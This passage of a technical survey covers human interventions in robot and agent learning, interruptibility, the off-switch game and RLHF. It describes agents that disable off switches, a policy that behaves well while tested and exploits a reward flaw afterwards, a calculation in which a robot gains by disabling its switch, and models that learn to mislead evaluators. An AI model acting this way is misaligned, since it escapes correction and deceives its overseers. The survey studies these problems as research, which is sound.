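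β is usually set near 0.95. If δ is 0.1 and a supervisor values her own action at 0.8, she will probably let an action worth 0.75 pass and stop one worth 0.6. She can be better at judging actions than performing them, as when someone recognises a bad parking manoeuvre but couldn't park the car herself.

This separation gives RLIF a theoretical advantage. Let G_judge be how far the policy that she uses as her standard falls short of the best possible one, and G_act how far her own actions fall short. The trained policy's shortfall is then at most

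min(G_judge, G_act) + δ·ε/(1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the trained policy chooses differently from her standard or from her. For DAgger, the same formula has G_act in place of the minimum, so poor corrections limit the result even when her judgement is good.

RLIF had a large advantage over HG-DAgger in simulations where a program played the expert. On a walking task, where 100 is the reference score for an optimal policy, the expert scored about 20. Policies trained with that expert scored 12 using HG-DAgger and 103 using RLIF. Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human expert and a real robot arm, which had to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm to spare. The arm succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes.

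However, the simulated expert was very observant. With β at 0.95, it objects to 95% of the actions it considers clearly worse and 5% of the others. In signal detection terms, that is a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.3, compared with 1.9 for the supervisor in the earlier worked example. With randomly timed interventions, RLIF's average score fell from 78 to 35 for turning a pen in a simulated hand, but only from 109 to 91 on a hopping task, so good timing can't explain all of RLIF's success at hopping.

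Developers can also rely less on the timing of interventions. In HIL-SERL, a later system from Luo's group, a person takes over during reinforcement learning and the system trains on her actions, but the reward comes from a detector that registers whether the robot has completed the task.

### Late, missed and needless interventions

*Late interventions* are normal because people need time to notice a problem. The operator in the Sirius experiments took about two seconds to react, so Sirius drops the 15 steps before each intervention. Suppose the coffee robot had begun to tilt the pod at step 2 and the person still took over at step 6. Intervention-weighted regression would imitate all four bad steps. Sirius would imitate two if it dropped only the last two steps before the takeover, and expert intervention learning would accept three. HG-DAgger would imitate none, but the person's actions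 would show only how to rescue a badly tilted pod, not how to keep it straight. RLIF would penalize step 5 and might need many runs to trace the problem back to step 2.

A longer window doesn't always help, because it also discards good steps. Two seconds may suit an operator who watches a robot arm closely, but a user who first sees a wrong date in an order summary may be catching it many actions after the mistake.

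Missed errors do more damage to methods that learn from the absence of intervention. If nobody notices a mistake, HG-DAgger learns nothing from it. Intervention-weighted regression and Sirius imitate it as normal behaviour, expert intervention learning treats it as acceptable, and RLIF gives it the highest reward. If people always overlook the same kind of error, RLIF does not train the policy to avoid it and may train it to make that error rather than ones people catch.

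Some recent evidence suggests caution about training on stretches where nobody intervened. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BlenDAgger* that doing so lowered the performance of their real robots. They suspected that the policy behaved worse in those stretches than it had in simulation, and they used the original demonstrations instead.

*Needless interventions* do little harm to HG-DAgger if the person acts well, since they add more correct examples. Sirius would discard some good steps. RLIF would penalize correct actions, with an effect that depends on where the interventions happen. If they happen at the same rate everywhere, every action looks slightly worse and their ranking hardly changes. But if the person intervenes mainly when the arm approaches the coffee machine, because that makes her nervous, the policy may learn to stay away from the machine.

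Some users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupted it only because they wanted to take the next step themselves. A system that treated these interruptions as punishment would learn that it had done something wrong when it hadn't.

### Results on robots

Mandlekar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, giving each the same amount of human data after an initial 30 demonstrations. One operator controlled a robot threading a rod through a ring, and three operators controlled a robot using a coffee machine. The operators steered the arm by moving a smartphone while watching a video in a web browser.

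| Training after the first demonstrations | Success, threading | Success, coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Corrections thus helped more than extra demonstrations only when the researchers used them well. Intervention-weighted regression still reached 85.6% on the coffee machine when applied to the data collected with HG-DAgger, so the difference came mostly from how the methods used the data. All the percentages are probably a little high, because the researchers reported the best version of each policy saved during training.

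Liu and colleagues found that Sirius outperformed intervention-weighted regression in all four tasks they tested, two of them on real robots, and that people had to intervene less over successive rounds. When they limited storage to 500 runs and discarded those with the least human intervention, the policy did at least as well as one trained on every run, even though one task had more than 3,000. But each task had a single operator, who had to watch the robot constantly.

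*ARMADA* (2025) reports that its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA began with more interventions because of a feature that rewinds the robot's movements, so its rate had more room to fall.

BlenDAgger changes what happens during the takeover. In HG-DAgger, the person has complete control of the arm. In BlenDAgger, the arm carries out a mixture,

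(1 − α)·(person's action) + α·(policy's action),

and the software stores the mixture for training. The policy's share α rises when the two actions point the same way and the situation resembles the training data, and falls when the person pushes harder. For example, if she moves the arm 10 mm to the left, the policy would have moved it 5 mm, and α is 0.4, the arm moves 8 mm.

When two of the researchers gave the corrections, BlenDAgger beat HG-DAgger on four of five tasks. On the two real-robot tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag, its success rate was at least 30 percentage points higher, or at least six more successes in 20 trials of each policy. Smith and colleagues think the mixture makes the corrections smoother and keeps the arm closer to familiar positions.

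Fourteen people also tried both methods. They had little experience of robots, as most users of a household robot would. They collected data faster with BlenDAgger, but with either method, the policies trained on their data improved less than those trained on the researchers' data.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tries to reduce the need for human corrections as the number of robots grows. Its 96 robots ran π0, a model from Physical Intelligence. People first trained the fleet's policy with demonstrations and HG-DAgger. After that, operators only reset the equipment and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Physical Intelligence's own training method, RECAP, also uses corrections. It estimates how good each recorded action was and counts the operators' corrective actions as good.

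When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end. It searches all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments, and the policy trains more often on the actions that followed in those successful attempts.

On a phone-packing task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, a drop from 25 failures to two in 120 test attempts. Across five tasks, the final rates were between 93.3% and 99.2% on robots that hadn't taken part in the training. The study suggests that corrections may matter most early on, when a policy has few successes of its own to copy. But a person still has to recognise success, and if she marks a badly packed phone as correct, the fleet may copy the fault.

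### Corrections in words

Most people can say what a robot did wrong, but taking over its arm requires equipment and some skill. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents OLAF, a system that turns these verbal corrections into training data. For example, if a robot that should fetch a jar of tomato sauce moves to the right of the jar, the user presses a stop button and types that the robot should move to its left.

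OLAF then gives a language model the positions of the robot and the objects, the user's correction, and a list of simple movements, such as left, right, up or a turn of the wrist. The model chooses the movement that best fits the correction. OLAF combines this movement with the robot's original actions from the last moments before the stop and retrains the policy on the result. In the coffee example, OLAF would rewrite steps 4 and 5, which Sirius discards. The policy can then learn to avoid the tilt as well as to recover from it.

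Corrections in words alone improved the success rate by an average of 17.8%. The method is crude because it uses one simple movement to correct the whole stretch before the stop, although asking the model about each step separately gave similar results. It also depends on the language model correctly interpreting what the user meant.

### How far a correction should reach

When a person tells the robot to "move to the left" to reach a jar of sauce, OLAF links the new movement to what the robot's cameras showed at the time, so that the policy can learn to move towards the jar. A general rule to move left would fail as soon as someone put the jar on the other side.

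The woman's correction raises the same question of *scope*, the set of cases to which a correction should apply. By changing the 15th to the 14th, she may mean only that this visit is on the 14th. Or she may want the agent to check the date against her request before every payment, or to prefer Saturdays. Learning to choose the 14th every month would be the least useful generalisation. The agent can't learn which she means from a loss that rewards the policy for imitating her click.

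In one of its design patterns, Microsoft recommends that a system offer to correct similar cases together and show the user how it decided they were related. Suppose an agent has sorted 40 receipts, and the user moves one from "travel" to "meals". The agent could list six others from the same café and offer to move them too. The user can then check the list before anything moves and leave out any receipts from the café's airport branch.

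Microsoft warns that users may not realise that one correction will change other items. It also notes that correcting the system can be dangerous or disruptive in some settings, such as driving. An offer to fix similar cases is a request from the system, so Horvitz's rule applies. The agent should apply the correction elsewhere without asking only if the user very likely wants this, or if a wrong guess would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

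The scope of a correction is harder to control with retraining than with a list of receipts. Changing a neural network's weights can affect situations that nobody thought about when they made the correction, and the user has no list to check.

### Training language-model agents on interruptions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) say in *Human Interventions as Labels* that developers of language-model agents mostly discard human interventions, although some use them as training data. Their experiment shows how a correction can affect cases where it isn't needed. An agent received a list of three items and a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and had to either act or ask one question. When only one item fitted the request, four of the five model families asked a needless question in 84% to 90% of cases. The fifth, Phi-4, did so in about 36%.

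A program made the interventions, although the paper's title suggests that people did. The program knew the right item and stepped in with the correct action whenever the agent asked an unnecessary question. People then judged a sample without seeing the program's verdicts and agreed with it closely. The labels are therefore reliable, but they lack the delays, misses and changes of mind that real users would add.

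The researchers used the labels to compare the models' internal activity before needless questions with their activity before correct actions, and found a direction in which the two differed. Pushing the activity along that direction turned between 72% and 100% of needless questions into correct actions, depending on the model family. Random directions changed at most one case in 74. In four families, the internal activity also showed that the request was clear even when the model asked a question, so better training in spotting ambiguity would probably not have helped those models.

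They then compared two ways of making the change permanent. The first was behavioural cloning on the program's corrections, and the second used the same data but changed only the layers that the earlier tests had identified. To succeed, a method had to remove needless questions but keep the useful ones, asked when two drafts really were addressed to Sam.

On Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted change met all the criteria on three samples of data, while cloning failed each time because it damaged behaviour the model should have kept. On three other model families, cloning did better and the restricted change failed. On Phi-4, the outcome varied from one training run to another. Zavattari and colleagues twice proposed a rule to predict which approach would suit a model, and both failed on new models. A developer would therefore have to test each model on cases the correction should leave alone, as well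 as on those it should fix.

Records from real users differ from these labels, and the differences affect the choice of method. When a developer rewrites the agent's code, she supplies an action to imitate, as in HG-DAgger. When she explains what is wrong, her message resembles a correction in OLAF. When she only presses stop, the system can learn only from the timing, as in RLIF, and the timing may be a poor guide to which of the agent's many earlier actions was at fault.

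The lack of an interruption is even weaker evidence of acceptable work with coding agents than with robots, because users in *SWE-chat* mostly objected after the agent had finished. A training method that counted every uninterrupted turn as acceptable would approve most of the work those users later criticised. Developers would need to wait for the user's next message before labelling a turn, and would still miss faults the user didn't notice.

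## How the prospect of correction changes what a system does

Developers train a system on corrections to improve its performance. This training can also change how the system behaves towards the person correcting it, because a system that learns from reward can earn more by avoiding either the mistake or the correction.

Orseau and Armstrong give a simple example in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

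Learning to stay indoors is fairly harmless. But if the robot could reach its own shutdown button, it would have the same reason to disable the button, because every trip outside would then earn the full reward.

### Interruptions that don't affect learning

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't bias what it learns in the long run. However often people have stopped it, it should come to act as if nobody would stop it again. For example, a warehouse robot that someone carries back inside would allow this and still go out the next time.

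Their method has two parts. The first is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy instead of an event in its surroundings. Let π be its normal policy and π_INT the policy it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. I(s) is 1 if someone has pressed the button in situation s and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the button works. The robot then follows

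θ·I(s)·π_INT + (1 − θ·I(s))·π.

The robot now records that it earned 0 for shutting down outside, not for trying to fetch a box, so its estimate for fetching a box stays at 1.

The second part is to choose an algorithm that uses these records in the right way. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate, Q, of the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the last action towards

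r + γ · (the highest Q of any action now available),

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount for delay. *Sarsa*, a similar algorithm, moves it towards

r + γ · (the Q of the action the robot actually takes next).

With no discount, Q-learning assigns stepping outside a value of 1, because the best action there is to fetch a box. Sarsa assigns it 0.5, because half the time the robot's next action is a forced shutdown. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot goes outside under Q-learning and stays inside under Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, Safe Sarsa, restores the value of 1 by replacing the forced action in the formula with one drawn from the robot's normal policy.

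Their proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation. If someone always stopped the robot at the door and the button always worked, the robot would never learn the value of fetching a box. The probability θ must therefore start below 1 and rise towards it, so the button must sometimes fail. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press fails with probability c/log t after t steps. If c is 1, the failure rate is about 14% after a thousand steps and 7% after a million, and few people would accept either rate for a robot near a cliff. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the learning.

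Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The agent is too demanding for any real computer to run, but the proof shows that great ability doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts a policy directly and includes the methods developers commonly use to train language models.

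Ignoring interruptions isn't always desirable either. If someone switches the robot off at two o'clock every night, it should plan to put down its box beforehand. Safe interruptibility also requires that an agent not learn to seek interruptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops a similar requirement from its definition, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage a shutdown. And a robot that learns nothing from being stopped will repeat the mistake that led someone to stop it. RLIF, which treats an intervention as negative reward, avoids that problem but gives the robot a reason to escape the supervisor's notice.

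### When someone replaces the agent's action

An agent may choose one action and carry out another because a human interrupts it, a safety filter blocks its choice, or a damaged motor turns the wrong way. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes all of these cases with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the situations, the actions, the rewards and how each action changes the situation. The modified version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in situation s when the agent's policy is π. Because this probability can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in one place before trusting it in another.

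An agent can evade a supervisor by changing its surroundings, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that it passes the supervisor's checks. Langlois and Everitt tested which algorithms learn to do either.

In the main test, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulation of it. Completing the task properly earns 2 points in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

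| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
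| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Completes properly | Completes properly | 1.8 |

Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, learns from the actions its own policy would have chosen, and ignores the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that were actually taken, so it avoids the setting where the supervisor will step in. Evolution strategies tries many versions of a policy and favours those that collect the most reward, whatever the reason. In all 100 training runs, it produced a policy that behaved well during testing and exploited the flaw afterwards.

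Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here despite their very poor scores, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward has a flaw. This is a good argument if the supervisor investigates why the agent keeps failing.

A second experiment shows a drawback of ignoring replaced actions. An agent crossing a grid could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and in a separate test they did not disable an off switch. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Drunkenness and interruption both replace the agent's chosen action, so an algorithm that ignores replaced actions ignores both. A designer can sometimes separate them by recording drunkenness as a change in the environment and interruption as a replaced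 action. But someone would have to make that distinction for every kind of damage a real robot might suffer, and these test problems were small enough for the algorithms to explore almost completely.

### The off-switch game

A Q-learning agent tolerates interruption because it acts as if nobody will ever change its behaviour, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls ignorance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) relies on uncertainty instead. Its robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is, so it can benefit when she decides to stop it.

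The robot is considering a single action and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting her allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot doesn't.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6·1 + 0.4·0 = 0.6. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always decides correctly is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

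Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability q. Deferring is then worth

0.6·(1 − q) − 0.4·q = 0.6 − q,

which exceeds 0.2 only while q is below 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by disabling the switch. The limit of 0.4 is also the chance that the robot's action is wrong, and the two match whenever the robot is more likely to be right than wrong. A robot that is right 95% of the time has a reason to defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

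Human supervisors both miss errors and raise false alarms, which limits when the rule gives a robot a reason to defer. With these payoffs, the condition is the same as the one for a reviewer to improve an AI's yes-or-no answers. For the supervisor who catches 60% of errors and objects to 5% of right actions, the robot again has a reason to defer only if it is right less than about 92% of the time. Catching every error would raise that limit only to about 95%, but halving her false alarms while still catching 60% of errors would raise it to 96%.

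Real supervisors may do much worse. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of people refused a plainly dangerous command, and users of its coding agent reject about 3% of approval prompts. If a supervisor caught 13.6% of bad actions and wrongly rejected 3% of good ones, the robot would have a reason to defer only while it was right less than about 82% of the time. The two figures come from different groups, and the true limit could be higher because some of the rejected prompts were presumably for bad actions. Still, the calculation shows that people who approve nearly everything give a capable agent little reason to wait for them.

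The case for deferring is stronger when a wrong action would do much more harm than a right one would do good. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the robot does better to wait for the supervisor who stops 60% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones, unless it is right more than 99.9% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their formula, someone who chooses wrongly 27% of the time when an action is worth +1 or −1 does so only 5% of the time when it is worth +3 or −3. The hotline workers who handled the highest-risk families correctly regardless of the displayed score seem to fit this assumption. But someone who cares a great deal about a database can still miss the command that deletes it.

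An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with too little confidence doesn't choose useful actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### Objections to the game's assumptions

The game leaves out the burden that asking places on the human. In the example, deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time is worth 0.4, so the robot should act without her if the burden on her attention is greater than 0.2. This will often be the case for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps.

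The robot also needs a correct model of the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines a wider family of models that includes the game, shows that a robot can ignore a shutdown command if a programmer mistakenly reverses a sign in its representation of the person's preferences. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) similarly finds that a robot with the wrong idea of what people might want becomes overconfident and obeys too little. This is a serious objection because people most need to stop a system when something in it is wrong, and it is another reason to keep the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning.

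Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that it will learn what people actually prefer. That doubt can be reasonable because, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, nobody can infer both a person's wishes and her rationality from her behaviour without further assumptions. If she presses stop, she may dislike the action or may have misunderstood it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn her preferences might disable the switch, gather that information and only then decide.

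Finally, the game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

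| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. But if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only with the new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Under the best plan, then, the assistant sometimes acts without asking even a perfectly rational user, because it has information she lacks.

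If the assistant tells her which code it has, she can allow exactly the two combinations that work, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But they also found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the assistant defer less. An agent's summary of its own work is a form of limited communication.

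*Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that an agent of this type shuts down when it should. One is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown, but real supervisors regularly do. Another is that the agent knows what the person has observed. The woman buying museum tickets violates this condition whenever she remembers something her friend said over breakfast that the agent doesn't know about.

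### Training on human approval

A system can also escape correction if its mistakes become harder to see. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. This rewards answers that look right, which are usually but not always right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to recognise. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers tried two reward models for the story task, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots' answers. They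 rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because they had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

They then had people judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements. The catch rates below cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

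| Task and reward | Change in approval | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's story answers, worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests.

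These results suggested that ordinary training could weaken human oversight, but later work has cast doubt on whether the training was ordinary. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the stories at all. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check its answers, so it could learn little except how to sound persuasive. The code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

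Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general story reward with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, but they still didn't see it fall while the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. They say the original team considered the reward models' limited information part of the design.

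The critique leaves largely intact Wen's finding that people given these answers missed more of the errors, but it undermines the claim that standard training would produce such answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

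The important factor seems to be whether the source of the reward can check the answer. A user who approves an agent's work after reading only its summary is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. Developers who train on approvals could therefore record what users looked at before approving, and exclude approvals from those who never opened the order or ran the code.

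## Designs that combine human interruption with requests from the system

A user can interrupt a wrong action only while watching the agent, and few people want to watch one for long. An agent that asks for help lets the user do something else, but it asks only when its calculations indicate uncertainty, and many wrong actions occur without that signal. Each design therefore misses errors that the other could catch.

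| | The agent has a sign of doubt | The agent has no sign of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A watching user would notice | Either works, and a request saves her attention | Only an interruption works, as with the wrong museum date |
| A watching user would probably miss it | Only a request works, as when an agent can't find a price and guesses one | Neither works, as with a security flaw in code that runs normally |

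Suppose a half-attentive user notices 30% of errors by herself. The agent requests her input on half of its errors, and she recognises 80% of those when asked, so requests alone catch 40% of all errors. If the two methods are independent, together they catch 1 − (1 − 0.3)·(1 − 0.4), or 58%. The total could be as low as 40%, if she notices only errors that requests would also catch, or as high as 70%, if no error would be caught both ways.

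Requests may also make the user less alert, as the computer aid apparently did to the students in Skitka's flight simulation. If she relied on the agent's questions and her own catch rate fell to 10%, the combination would catch 46%, barely more than the requests alone.

### Advice on a budget

Research on programs that teach other programs shows the same trade-off. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor let an experienced teacher give a limited number of pieces of advice to a student that was learning by trial and error. To spend the advice well, the teacher estimates how much the choice of action matters in a situation s:

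I(s) = (highest Q of any action) − (lowest Q of any action),

where Q is the teacher's estimate of future reward. Under *mistake-correcting advice*, the student announces its next action, and the teacher uses up a piece of advice only if I(s) is above a threshold and the announced action is wrong.

The budget lasts longer this way because the teacher gives no advice when the student is already about to do the right thing. But the budget limits only how often the teacher gives advice, and she still has to check every announcement to find the mistakes. A program can do that easily, but a person would have to watch constantly, which Kamar, in *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, called unrealistic.

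*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) divided the decision about when to give advice between the student agent and its teacher. The student asks when it seems to need advice, and the teacher checks its intended action only after it asks, correcting it if necessary. According to Kamar's review, this took less of the teacher's attention than advice the teacher initiated, and the students learned about as much. For example, if a student asks at 100 of its 1,000 decisions, the teacher checks 100 actions instead of 1,000.

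Nobody sees the mistakes among the other 900. Those mistakes matter less for a student in training, because it will probably meet the same situation again and may ask next time. A user whose agent buys tickets once doesn't get a second chance, so designs that train a student equally well may not protect a user from errors equally well.

### Asking when a situation is new or risky

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, worked out in detail when a robot should ask. Their method is robot-gated and uses two tests.

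*Novelty* measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Like the doubt in HG-DAgger, it depends on how much several versions of the policy disagree. *Risk* is 1 minus an estimate of the robot's chance of reaching its goal, discounted for delay. The robot needs both tests because a familiar situation can still be difficult. For example, the robot may have approached a peg with a ring many times and still be likely to jam the ring against the side.

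The robot asks for help if

novelty > δ₁ or risk > β₁,

and takes control back when

‖robot's action − person's action‖² < δ₂ and risk < β₂.

The supervisor sets only a budget, which was 1% of steps in the experiments. The software then chooses δ₁ and β₁ so that 1% of the situations the robot has visited exceed each of them. To decide when the robot takes back control, it sets β₂ to the median risk of those situations and δ₂ to the average gap between the robot's and the person's actions during earlier interventions. Because β₂ is much lower than β₁, the robot doesn't take back control as soon as the risk dips below the level at which it asked for help. If it did, control might switch back and forth rapidly. The 1% applies separately to novelty and risk, so the robot can ask for help nearly twice as often as budgeted. In the simulation, novelty triggered a switch in 1.15% of steps and risk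 in 0.79%.

In that simulation, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The success rates below are for the trained robot working alone, and the other figures are averages over successful training runs.

| Method | Who decides when the person takes over | Interventions per run | Human actions per run | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nobody | – | – | 24% |
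| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73% |

Removing either test lowered ThriftyDAgger's success rate to 49%. Its advantage over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret, because the person performed more than twice as many actions per run with ThriftyDAgger. The advantage may come from the robot asking for help at better moments, or just from the additional training data.

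Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as C·(L + I), where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching for each one, and I is the number of actions the supervisor performs each time. With the unrounded figures, the burden is 1.49·L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger and 0.88·L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's burden is smaller only if switching takes more than about 38 steps per takeover, in a task that takes about 100 steps. But the formula leaves out the attention that HG-DAgger requires between takeovers, and reducing that attention is the main reason to let the robot ask for help.

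The need for continuous attention mattered a great deal when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three continuously, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2, even though participants played a memory game between requests for help. But requests don't always help. SafeDAgger made 22 requests per session, compared with eight for ThriftyDAgger, and its robots completed only three tasks.

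Both tests depend on the robot's own estimates. If someone gives the robot the wrong cylinder as its goal, it may carry out the wrong task while every situation looks familiar and every estimate of success is high.

### Learning from a person when to ask

A fixed test of uncertainty can miss situations where the agent needs help and request help where it doesn't. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) illustrates both errors in simulated driving. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the expert saw a need to step in, but the uncertainty test did not request help. Later, the test requested help on a curve that the agent was handling well.

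The *adaptive intervention mechanism*, or AIM, starts with human interruption and then switches to requests from the agent. An expert watches the first two runs and takes over when she sees fit. The software uses these takeovers to train a score for the agent's actions. It pushes the score towards −1 for the expert's action and towards +1 for the agent's action if the two clearly differ. It also passes scores back to earlier steps, so that the agent can ask for help before it reaches a dangerous situation. From the third run on, the agent asks for help whenever its next action scores higher than 95% of its actions in the situations it has visited. It resumes driving once its action is close enough to the expert's.

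As the agent gets better at imitating the expert, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's and the scores fall. The agent therefore stops requesting help in situations it has learned to handle, whereas ThriftyDAgger kept requesting help in the same places.

Each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. With HG-DAgger, the expert had to watch every step, so the agent drove only 2,000 steps. The AIM agent drove about 7,700 because the expert didn't have to watch most of them. It then completed 82% of test drives, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. When Cai and colleagues removed the part that passes scores back to earlier steps, AIM's success rate fell to 57%.

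The expert in the AIM experiments, however, was a neural network that took over whenever the agent's action differed from its own by more than a set amount, so it never missed such a difference or reacted late. A person would take over only when she noticed an error. AIM can therefore reduce the attention she needs to give, but it may also miss the errors she misses.

### Leaving the timing to a second agent

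*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a second agent to choose among three ways of controlling a robot arm. The agent can let the learning policy act, steer the arm back towards a recorded successful run, or use a program that plans the movement from the objects' estimated positions. It learns which choice works best, with small penalties for using help and taking a long time.

Such an agent could easily overuse the reliable helpers and leave the policy no chance to practise. The software therefore runs the policy unaided at regular intervals and measures its progress along the recorded path. After several good results, it lengthens the unaided periods. A person can still take over at any time, but only as a safety override outside this scheme.

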